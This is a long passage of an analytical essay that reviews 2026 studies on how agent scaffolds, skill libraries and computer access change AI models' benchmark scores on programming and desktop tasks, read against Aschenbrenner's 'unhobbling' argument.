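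*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds.

That figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. The gap was 14 points with those runs counted as failures. The simple loop also had different tools, with its own web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have made up for part of what the simple loop lacked.

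### Studies that find small differences

In February 2026, METR asked whether its own scaffolds were making models look weaker than they are. It usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, in two scaffolds called ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best one.

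Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and had tuned them for their own models, but METR found no clear benefit over the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. METR resampled its results many times. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%.

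To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR gave it a budget four times as large, which barely changed the estimate. METR did find behaviour poorly suited to tests with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end after the plan had started to go wrong. People mostly use these products interactively and can correct such mistakes, so the products may be more useful in an office than in METR's tests.

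*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between any two scaffolds. Only the largest difference came close to statistical significance.

The three scaffolds did affect how the agents failed, and the pattern was similar with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A scaffold's typical failures can therefore carry over to another model even when the scaffold gives no model much of an advantage.

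OpenCode also used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev mention that part of this gap may come from how tokens were counted. The figures for Goose with one of the models work out to about 750 tokens a turn, which seems too few for an agent that has to process its instructions and history again each turn.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used a private suite of 256 programming tasks so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The main comparison used 80 tasks selected from the suite and tested two models, each in its developer's scaffold and in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's scaffold than in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

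For Opus, however, the average combined opposite results on two kinds of task. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from company software and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. If it holds up, the choice of scaffold matters for both kinds of task, but an advantage on one doesn't reliably predict an advantage on the other.

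Small differences between scaffolds also appear outside programming. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, the choice of scaffold changed scores by less than a point on average, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points.

### Why the studies disagree

Few of these studies measured how much a score varies when the same model and scaffold are run again on the same tasks. Liu and Han (2026) did in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, by running some combinations of model and scaffold two or three times on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They tested seven models and three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

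On the 45 hardest tasks, an identical rerun typically flipped 13% of outcomes between success and failure. Switching the scaffold also flipped 13%, while switching the model flipped 26%. When only one scaffold solved a task in one run, that scaffold was no more likely than chance to be the only one to solve it in the next.

Results from a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a larger set of 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in one run. In the next run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. The difference was statistically significant in that run, but not when both runs were combined.

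The number of tasks matters for the same reason. Liu and Han calculated that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a single run of each scaffold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Small studies can therefore miss real effects, and the effects they report are likely to be overestimates.

The table shows how far the choice of scaffold moved the score of an unchanged model.

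| Study | Kind of task | Number of tasks | Runs per combination | Gap between best and worst scaffold, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Software faults | 350 | 3 | 10 to 24 |
| Yao and colleagues | Office and technical work | 274 | 1 | 5 to 10 in nine models, 39 in one |
| Starace | General-assistant questions | 139 | 3 | 3 to 28 |
| Vats and Golev | Command-line tasks | 50 | 1 | 2 and 8 |
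| Liu and Han | Software faults | Up to 445 | 1 or 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Arjmandi | Private programming tasks | 80 | 2 | About 1 |

Zheng and colleagues used 350 tasks and three runs, so chance cannot explain the gaps they found. The quality of the worst scaffold is a better explanation. Their test of OpenClaw, one of the seven scaffolds, shows how much a poor connection can lower a score. In a bare version, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format that another program applies to the code. OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks this way, and 69% of its patches were too badly formatted to apply.

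Zheng and colleagues then let the same model edit the files directly, and the benchmark's software produced the patch from the changed files. The success rate rose to 71.2%. This is a clear case of unhobbling, because the model could already repair the faults, but having to format its changes as a patch had hidden that ability. However, the obstacle was specific, and removing it gives only a one-time gain.

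Liu and Han traced their largest loss to a similar cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. The model's responses sometimes hit a length limit. Claude Code then told the model to continue, but OpenCode let the attempt end. Raising the limit seemed to recover some of the lost tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

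Limited context can also be such an obstacle. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of a scaffold, one of which shortens old tool results and steps in when work stalls. With a context window of about 20,000 tokens, this version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the two versions had similar results on the same benchmark, in line with Fan and colleagues' finding that context management helps most when the window is small.

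So a scaffold helps much more when the baseline blocks the model than when the baseline already works. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that obstacles can hide ability, but it gives less support to the idea that better scaffolds will keep releasing more. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold did not significantly improve a fixed model's results but nearly doubled its token use.

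Cost explains another part of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues based much of their case on the price of reaching a given accuracy, and scaffolds often differ far more in price than in success rate. The savings from a cheaper scaffold also don't carry over reliably from one model to another. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode with GLM-5.3-Flash, but with Claude Opus 5.5 the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

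One reason is that scaffolds use tokens in different ways. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent, which has the shortest instructions, sends 800. Mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and reread a growing history at each step.

A cheaper scaffold can make more work worth automating, which matters for Aschenbrenner's economic forecast, but it does not show that the model is more capable than people thought.

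### Does a model do best in its developer's scaffold?

Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the HAL benchmarks. They suggest that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code and adjust the scaffold to suit them. If so, part of the gain would come from training, and running other models in Claude Code would not reproduce that part.

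Liu and Han report that, in one study, models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. The base models' scores varied far less. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned to work in a particular setting and could not fully apply the skill elsewhere.

The leading commercial models depend less on which scaffold they run in. METR found no advantage from running Anthropic's models in Claude Code or OpenAI's in Codex, and Arjmandi found none on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the other tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

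These models may have trained in many scaffolds, or their skills may be general enough to work with different tools. Either would help Aschenbrenner's remote worker, which has to work with whatever software a company already uses. But almost all of this evidence comes from programming, where every scaffold shares the command line as an interface.

### Scaffolds that improve themselves

Researchers can have a model study its own failures and rewrite its instructions and tools, instead of designing a scaffold by hand. The resulting scaffold shows what the model was missing. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method for all 24 combinations of eight programming languages and three models.

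Every combination started from a short prompt and a command line. The model worked on 20 software bugs, looked for causes of failure and proposed changes to the scaffold. It predicted what each change would do, and the next round tested the prediction. After three rounds, Yang and colleagues tried the scaffold on 50 bugs that had not been used to develop it.

The evolved scaffolds improved on the starting point in most of the 24 combinations, and in 14 they did at least as well as the human-designed mini-SWE-agent. Many of the repairs addressed careless mistakes. An agent might edit a test file, which made a correct solution fail the official tests, submit code that did not compile, or never run the test it was supposed to pass.

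In these cases, the model could have succeeded by taking a step it already knew how to take. Yang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold closes the gap between what a model can do and what it does, without extending what it can do. This is Aschenbrenner's claim on a small scale, with the obstacle identified in each case.

The Python results fit this explanation. All three models already avoided most of these mistakes in Python, and the scaffolds brought almost no gain there. The scaffolds also did little for GPT-5-mini in any language. It already made few careless mistakes, so most of its remaining failures came from not finding the fault or not knowing how to repair it. However, each model had to improve its own scaffold, so GPT-5-mini may also have been poor at writing one.

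Yang and colleagues then took scaffolds evolved for one language and used them unchanged in another. The transferred scaffolds helped in 18 of 20 cases but did worse than the scaffold evolved for the new language in 14. The general advice, such as checking that code compiles before submitting it, carried over, but 20% to 40% of each scaffold consisted of exact commands, file locations and conventions that did not.

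A single scaffold distilled from the shared advice recovered 48% to 68% of the gains in Java, C++ and TypeScript. So roughly half of the gains came from advice that applies across programming, and much of the rest came from more specific knowledge. Moving from Java to C++ is also a smaller change than moving from programming to other office work.

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues used an automatic method called Meta-Harness to improve GenericAgent. The evolved version scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than the original across the three models. But Meta-Harness had used feedback from the same tasks on which the gain was later measured, so the improvements may be specific to those tasks.

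### Skill libraries

Developers can also write down the local knowledge in advance. Several coding agents now accept skill libraries in a common format. The scaffold shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model can then load the full instructions, which may include scripts and reference material.

The best evidence on the value of skills comes from SkillsBench, a study of 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *SkillBuffBench*. The average score rose by 16.6 percentage points when people chose the right skills for each task. The gain varied widely between fields and scaffolds, and models did worse with skills on 13 of the tasks.

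Skills that the model wrote for itself were not as useful. If a skill library only reminded a model of what it already knew, the model should have been able to write much of it itself. This suggests that good skills mostly supply knowledge the model lacks, although a model might also know a procedure and fail to write it down well.

The 16.6-point gain probably overstates how much a skill library would help in practice, because a person had already decided which knowledge each task needed. An agent with a large library has to notice that a skill applies, choose it over similar ones and then follow it. Dong and colleagues have designed an experiment to measure how much of the gain remains, comparing no skills, skills chosen by a person and a library that the agent searches itself. By November 2026 they had not reported results, and the suite contained only four tasks, all from materials science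 and biology.

Even with perfect selection, a skill library can help only with the kinds of task that someone has written about. A company that wants one agent for payroll, customer complaints and supplier contracts would need good skills for all three. The agent could become very useful, but its range would come from the library as much as from the model.

### What scaffolds do to rankings

Scaffolds complicate leaderboards, which people often use to compare models' abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed much the same across scaffolds on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks. They give the hypothetical example of a model that ranks 20th with one scaffold and third with another.

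In the scores from Yao and colleagues, Kimi-K3 ranks ninth of ten models in Claude Code and third in Hermes. Its exact rank in Hermes means little, because the models around it are within half a point of one another. But its average score is 8.2 points higher in Hermes than in Claude Code, which moves it from near the bottom of the list to the group just behind the leader. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, ranks first in six of the seven scaffolds and second in the other.

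Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching scaffolds to models helps. They chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then tried these pairings on new tasks. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, the pairings raised the share of tasks with full marks by about 2.6 percentage points and left average scores almost unchanged. Some of a pairing's apparent advantage therefore carries over to new tasks, but most of it does not.

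A good shared scaffold loses little performance on average. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends that benchmark designers either fix the scaffold or vary models and scaffolds together and report how much each contributes. Gundlach and colleagues suggest testing with a product's own scaffold to learn how the product will perform, and trying several scaffolds and taking the best result to learn a model's limits.

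Using a model's best score across several scaffolds fits the idea of latent capability, but luck can inflate that score. If a model's measured score varies by a few points from run to run, the highest of seven scores will usually be above its true level even when all the scaffolds are equally good.

### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

If scaffolds make up for weaknesses, better models should gain less from them. Several results fit this pattern. In Yao and colleagues' tests, models with higher average scores had less variation between scaffolds, with a correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, the extreme case. But even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, the share of tasks that earned full marks varied by about 9 points between scaffolds.

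*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in public results on fixing software bugs. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with a stronger model. Liu and Han removed parts of Claude Code and found that Claude Opus 5 solved nearly the same number of the 45 hardest tasks without either its file-editing tools or its command line.

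Before collecting data, Starace registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On GAIA's easier questions, the leading models' scores did vary less between scaffolds than those of the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On the harder questions, however, Claude Opus 4.7 varied more than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 once he excluded the spoiled runs. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points, so the company that made the model seemed to matter more than its strength.

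Hu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, on three kinds of programming work. OpenCode's extra features mainly helped weaker models when the task was fixing bugs, but they helped stronger models more on more open-ended work, such as building a whole program. Only fairly capable models could reliably use the extra tools and procedures.

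This makes sense if scaffolds help differently on routine and difficult tasks. On routine tasks, they supply good habits that strong models already have. On tasks near the limit of a model's ability, they add options, such as delegating part of a job, that a weak model would misuse. Extra features don't always help, even with strong models. Hu and colleagues found that better tools and helpers designed for the task were the most reliable additions, while compressing the history and adding general-purpose helpers could make results worse.

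On open-ended work, models had to become more capable before an elaborate scaffold helped them much. This weakens the claim that models of GPT-4's class already had most of the ability that office work requires. If weaker models had that ability and lacked only the right surroundings, the scaffold should have helped them most. The pattern supports Aschenbrenner's forecast more, because better models and better scaffolds then reinforce each other on the long, loosely defined projects that he expected a remote worker to handle.

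## Does access to a computer release general ability?

Most of the scaffold studies concerned programming, where the model types commands and reads text. In other office jobs, people also click and drag items on a screen. A computer-use agent is a model that operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, sometimes with a command line as well. Aschenbrenner considered computer access the most straightforward of his three remedies. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* illustrates the lack of such access with GPT-4o, which could search the web but could not use Microsoft Excel.

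If access releases a general ability, scores should jump soon after developers connect a capable model to a screen and mouse. The model should need little special training, and results should be similar across applications, because a model that already understands budgets and calendars would need only a way to reach them. If computer use is mainly a matter of engineering, gains should come more slowly and depend on which software appears in the training data and what instructions people have written in advance.

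### One step of a computer-use agent

The best-known test of these agents is OSWorld, which runs each task on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes what the agent sees and can do there. A typical step runs as follows:

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and gives it to the model with the task and a record of earlier steps. It may add a text description of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen.
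2. The model decides what to do next, such as opening the Format menu.
3. The model finds that menu in the image and works out its coordinates. Researchers call this grounding.
4. The model sends an action, such as a click at those coordinates, a keyboard shortcut or some text.
5. The scaffold carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, which the model can use to check the result.

The agent repeats this until it finishes, it reaches a step limit, or something crashes. A program then checks the machine's final state to determine whether the task succeeded.

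Any of these steps can go wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that a model may identify the right button but click slightly off it. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recorded many such errors on macOS. GPT-5.4 needed five attempts, a few pixels apart, to turn on one small switch. It also produced the table title "Tabatable 111le 1" because it had failed to select the old text before typing the new.

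Other errors come from misreading the result of an action or failing to respond to it. Qwen3VL-32B issued the same search command 40 times in a row because it could not detect from the screenshots that the terminal window was inactive. Claude Opus 4.6 detected that its clicks on a sidebar had no effect but kept clicking the same spot. A model can also carry out an action correctly when the action itself is wrong, as when GPT-5.4 once put a reminder's date in its title instead of setting a due date.

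These errors make it hard to tell whether a model fails because of a constraint or because it lacks the ability. A model may be able to work out exactly what a budget should contain but be unable to click the right cell. Giving it a mouse removes one obstacle, but using the mouse requires precise vision, which a text conversation does not.

### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

*OSWorld* (Xie et al., April 2024) presented 369 tasks involving web browsers, desktop applications and files. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model 12%. The models mainly struggled with grounding, which means locating the right elements on the screen, and with knowing how to operate the software.

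Those models already had a screen, a mouse and a keyboard two months before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, so access alone had not produced the jump we would expect if it released general ability. Aschenbrenner expected progress in image processing to make computer use possible, so he could answer that the models still needed better vision. But better vision is an improvement in the model, so he would be giving up the claim that the models already had the full ability and lacked only access.

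Anthropic released the first widely available computer-use model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024. AIgazine's *The Race to Human-Level Computer Use*, citing Anthropic staff, puts performance on OSWorld at about 8% that month and 61% a year later. The 8% figure is lower than the 12% in the original study, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups. AIgazine is also not a strong source for exact values.

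Other accounts show a similar climb. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an intermediate score of just over 40% on tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. A later Epoch AI review puts the best models at almost 70%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced a harder successor to the test, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a corrected version of the original by June 2026.

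The best score went from far below the human rate to above it in about two years. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figure comes from the original tasks, some of which were faulty. The rise was fast but fairly steady, and it came alongside new models and more training on interfaces. This fits the engineering account better than a sudden release of general ability, though better general models may have contributed much of the rise.

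### How many tasks need the screen?

A high score on OSWorld doesn't necessarily show skill with a mouse. Epoch AI inspected all 361 tasks in a recent version, which excluded eight that required Google Drive. Most take fewer than ten actions, counting clicks, text entries and keyboard commands. In a typical task, the agent must fill the background of an image with green while leaving the object in front unchanged.

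About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but the agent can find the file and edit it with a short script.

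OSWorld's scoring allows agents to bypass the graphical interface, since it checks only the final state. On the official leaderboard, agents with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than agents limited to the screen. Epoch AI also found that models without such a tool downloaded packages that could help them avoid the graphical interface.

Part of the rise in scores may therefore reflect better programming, but programming can't explain all of it. Even if Claude Opus 4.8 solved every task in both of Epoch AI's groups, about 45% of the total, it would have needed another 38.5 points to reach 83.5%. That means solving 70% of the remaining 55% of tasks, which depend heavily on the screen. This calculation assumes that Epoch AI's proportions also apply to the version Claude was tested on.

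That assumption is uncertain because OSWorld's developers keep revising it. A July 2025 update changed most of the task instructions, and later revisions changed about another 10%. When a correction makes an impossible task possible, scores can rise without any improvement in the models. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of tasks and thought many more had somewhat ambiguous instructions, so some of the gain may come from models getting better at guessing what the person wanted.

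### Longer work in OSWorld 2.0

The median task takes a person about two minutes in the original OSWorld and about 1.6 hours in *OSWorld 2.0*. The new test has 108 tasks and 31 purpose-built copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's portal, finds receipts in an inbox, matches them to bank charges and looks up employee details in an old report. A new email can arrive while it works and change what the claim should contain.

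Claude Opus 4.8 did best but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The table gives results for five of the models. The first three could take several actions per step, and the other two could take only one.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | About $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | About $34 |
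| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | About $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | About $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | About $2 |

At first sight, the length of the new tasks could by itself explain the fall from 83.5%. OSWorld tasks take about 30 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on the new tasks when it took one action at a time. An agent that gets 99.5% of its actions right and never corrects a mistake would complete a 30-step task 86% of the time and a 318-step task 20% of the time.

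Agents completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. But length doesn't explain why so many short tasks were hard. Of the tasks that people could finish within half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. For example, one booking site shows a pop-up that keeps moving. People close it easily, but an agent working from still images clicks where it used to be.

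The agents could mostly click, type and write code well enough. They failed more often because they forgot a condition, missed a message that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking the user, or submitted work without checking it. Less than 7% of their activity was recovering from and repairing mistakes.

In his footnote on long projects, Aschenbrenner expected models to need new training to learn most of these skills. Access to a computer showed that the models lacked them. It also gave the models more ways to detect errors, since the evidence was usually on the screen or in a file, but they often didn't look for it or didn't act on what they found.

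### Why 72.6% and 20.6% measure different things

OpenAI later reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which seems to imply that completion had more than tripled in a few months. However, OpenAI's figure includes partial credit. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two measures as follows, where sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks:

Partial credit = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

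Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

OSWorld 2.0 tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. An agent that meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% partial credit but no credit for completing the task. An expense claim with one wrong account code can therefore earn almost full partial credit, even though the company might reject it.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8% in the same run, so it must have received about 43% of the available credit, on average, on the tasks it didn't complete. The 72.6% is also a partial score and should be compared with the 54.8%, which makes the improvement about 18 points. A partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any completion rate from zero to 72.6%, so we can't tell from it how many tasks the agent finished.

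Even two partial scores are comparable only if they come from the same tasks. The June results cover all 108 tasks, but *RSIAgent* used an offline subset of 82 tasks from a revised August release, so a score from that set-up could differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

### How far computer use lagged behind software work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared computer use with other kinds of task. Leading models had time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer-use tasks that rely on vision. A model with a 100-minute horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on these tasks.

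If language models had general ability and lacked only access to a computer, the gap should not be this wide, since the computer-use agents did have access. METR warns that the estimate for any one benchmark is noisy, but a factor of at least 40 is hard to attribute to noise alone. A lack of general knowledge alone can't explain the gap either, because many computer-use tasks are trivial for someone who can see the screen.

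The trend gives more support to Aschenbrenner's forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in other domains, starting from different levels. If horizons in computer use double every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap means that computer use would reach a given horizon 21 to 27 months after software work.

*OSWorld 2.0* gives a reason to doubt such a simple projection. Tasks that took people longer also took agents more steps, but the agents' success depended heavily on what a task required them to see and track. A model that becomes able to complete software tasks twice as long may be little better at following a moving object or noticing that a message has changed its instructions. METR itself expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

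### Training models on interfaces

Developers trained models to use computers, in addition to giving them access. According to Fu and colleagues, early projects concentrated on grounding. A training example for grounding might pair a screenshot and the words "open the Format menu" with the menu's position on the screen. Later projects trained models to plan and choose actions. More recent models were trained in several stages, including reinforcement learning.

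Examples of whole computer sessions are harder to find than text because few people record every click and explain what it was for. One project that Fu and colleagues cite addressed this by having agents follow web tutorials and saving the sessions. Desktop tasks also suit reinforcement learning when a program can check the final state of the machine.

Some of the skill a model learns on one operating system carries over to another, but some is specific to the first system's menus and conventions. Epoch AI cites work by Wang and colleagues in which adding data from a second system improved a model's results on the first. But a model trained only on the first system did worse on the second than one trained on it directly.

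Specialised training also has limits. Fu and colleagues tested eight models from families built for graphical interfaces. Given only screenshots and a mouse, these models solved between 6.7% and 18.8% of the macOS tasks, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, solved 58.4%. GPT-5.4 is probably much larger, so Qwen3VL-32B is a fairer comparison. This general model solved 21.3%, while three specialised models of the same size solved 18.8%, 17.2% and 10.5%.

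This favours Aschenbrenner's view that general ability matters, but it doesn't show that interface training is unnecessary. Qwen3VL uses a built-in format for computer actions, which suggests its developer also trained it for such work. More plausibly, a model needs both general ability and the interface training that makes it usable. Specialisation also seems to have had a drawback. Fu and colleagues could not use the specialised models in richer scaffolds because those models did not reliably produce the required commands.

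### MacAgentBench

Fu and colleagues' test gives the most direct evidence on what each kind of access contributes. They made four versions of each of 169 tasks in 25 macOS applications, varying the details and wording, for a total of 676. The tasks include adding a calendar event, creating a presentation, saving a code from an email and looking up a fact on the web to put in a reminder. About 60% of the tasks can involve both the graphical interface and a command line. Agents had up to 50 steps, and a program checked the result.

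The test used three scaffolds with different kinds of access:

- The plain agent receives screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard actions. It can open the Terminal application and type commands there, as a person would.
- AgentS3 divides the work among a planner, a reviewer, a coder and a component that locates things on the screen. It can also run code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications.
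- OpenClaw runs inside the Mac and can use the same kinds of action. It also has memory, web search and a library of 53 skills, many of which explain how to do a job with a command-line program.

Fu and colleagues tested eight general models in all three scaffolds and eight specialised models only as plain agents. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% of the tasks as a plain agent, 66.9% in AgentS3 and 73.7% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4's scores barely changed, at 58.4%, 58.9% and 60.7% respectively.

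Fu and colleagues tested whether OpenClaw's skills explained its results by separating tasks that a skill covered from tasks that no skill covered, leaving out unclear cases. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Skill exists: plain | Skill exists: AgentS3 | Skill exists: OpenClaw | No skill: plain | No skill: AgentS3 | No skill: OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
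| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9 | 84.3 | 89.4 | 16.2 | 48.8 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 | 45.6 | 41.9 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5 | 70.2 | 80.6 | 13.8 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 28.2 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 28.7 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 15.6 | 30.6 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 21.3 | 39.1 | 43.6 | 9.4 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 9.3 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
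| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes primarily from its skill library. On tasks without a skill, it did worse than the plain agent with five of the eight models. This result is important, but most of these five cases are weak evidence about skills. The two InternVL models scored zero on tasks with and without a skill because they could not call OpenClaw's tools correctly. Qwen3VL-8B lost only 0.6 points, which is nearly a tie, and Qwen3VL-32B lost 2.5 points, which is also small. GPT-5.4 was the only model that could use OpenClaw but did clearly worse with it, losing 11.9 points.

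OpenClaw roughly tripled Claude's and Gemini's success on tasks without a skill. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* reported that OpenClaw lost its whole advantage on such tasks, which is wrong for these two models.

For Claude, the skill library may well explain why OpenClaw beat AgentS3. OpenClaw was 5.1 points ahead where a relevant skill existed and about 3 points behind where none did. But the library can't explain most of the improvement over the plain agent, because that improvement was 29.4 points even without a relevant skill, compared with 33.5 points with one.

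The two groups of tasks also differ in difficulty. As a plain agent with no skill library, Claude solved 55.9% of the first group and 16.2% of the second. So the drop from 89.4% to 45.6% in OpenClaw cannot come entirely from missing skills. To measure the library's contribution directly, researchers would have to run OpenClaw on the same tasks with and without the library.

The plain scores may also understate what Claude can do with a mouse. Fu and colleagues had Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini send their actions as the same kind of Python code, whereas in *OSWorld 2.0* Claude used Anthropic's computer-control tool. If Claude had learned to work through that tool, the unfamiliar Python format may have hampered it, as the patch format hampered OpenClaw in software repair.

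A company that leaves an agent to handle its email overnight needs it to succeed consistently, and even the best combination was far from reliable. Claude in OpenClaw solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times. GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% at least once, but only 38.5% all four times.

### Is the command line a general interface?

A defender of the unhobbling argument could reply that the mouse was the wrong thing to test. A command line is itself a general interface, through which a model can manage files, install programs, fetch data from websites and control any application that accepts scripts, all in text. Language models are trained on a great deal of code, so the command line may be the form of access that best lets them use what they know. On this view, a skill that explains a command is more like an instruction manual than a solution.

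Claude's results support much of this reply. As a plain agent, it solved 81.0% of the multimedia tasks, many of which explicitly call for the terminal, but only 18.3% of the tasks in productivity applications such as Notes, Pages and Keynote. In AgentS3, which could use scripts to control applications, its productivity score rose to 68.8%. AgentS3 has no skill library, so it did not give Claude a procedure for each task. Claude seems to have been able to work out what most of these tasks required but lacked a workable way to carry them out.

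AgentS3 also added a planner, a reviewer and help locating things on the screen, so scripts may not account for all of its gains. Fu and colleagues attribute the gains on tasks without skills to collaboration among these components, but they didn't test the components separately. The improvement also wasn't universal, contrary to what they suggest. On tasks without a skill, GPT-5.4 scored 3.7 points lower in AgentS3 than as a plain agent. GPT-5.4 could already operate the screen fairly well, so easier access to scripts had less ability to release.

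Some tasks are harder to do from the command line. In the system category, which includes changing settings such as the accent colour, Claude fell from 63.6% in AgentS3 to 43.2% in OpenClaw, and GPT-5.4 fell from 52.3% as a plain agent to 36.4% in OpenClaw. The category has only 44 tasks, but the drops make sense because some settings are easier to find in a menu than to change with a command. Scripts are also little help in judging whether an edited video looks right.

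The longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* show the strength and weakness of working through code. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its activity on code, files and direct connections to software, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its activity about equally between those methods and the screen. GPT-5.5 was less likely to score zero on a task, and the two models earned nearly the same average partial credit. But when both could take several actions per step, Claude completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 13.0%.

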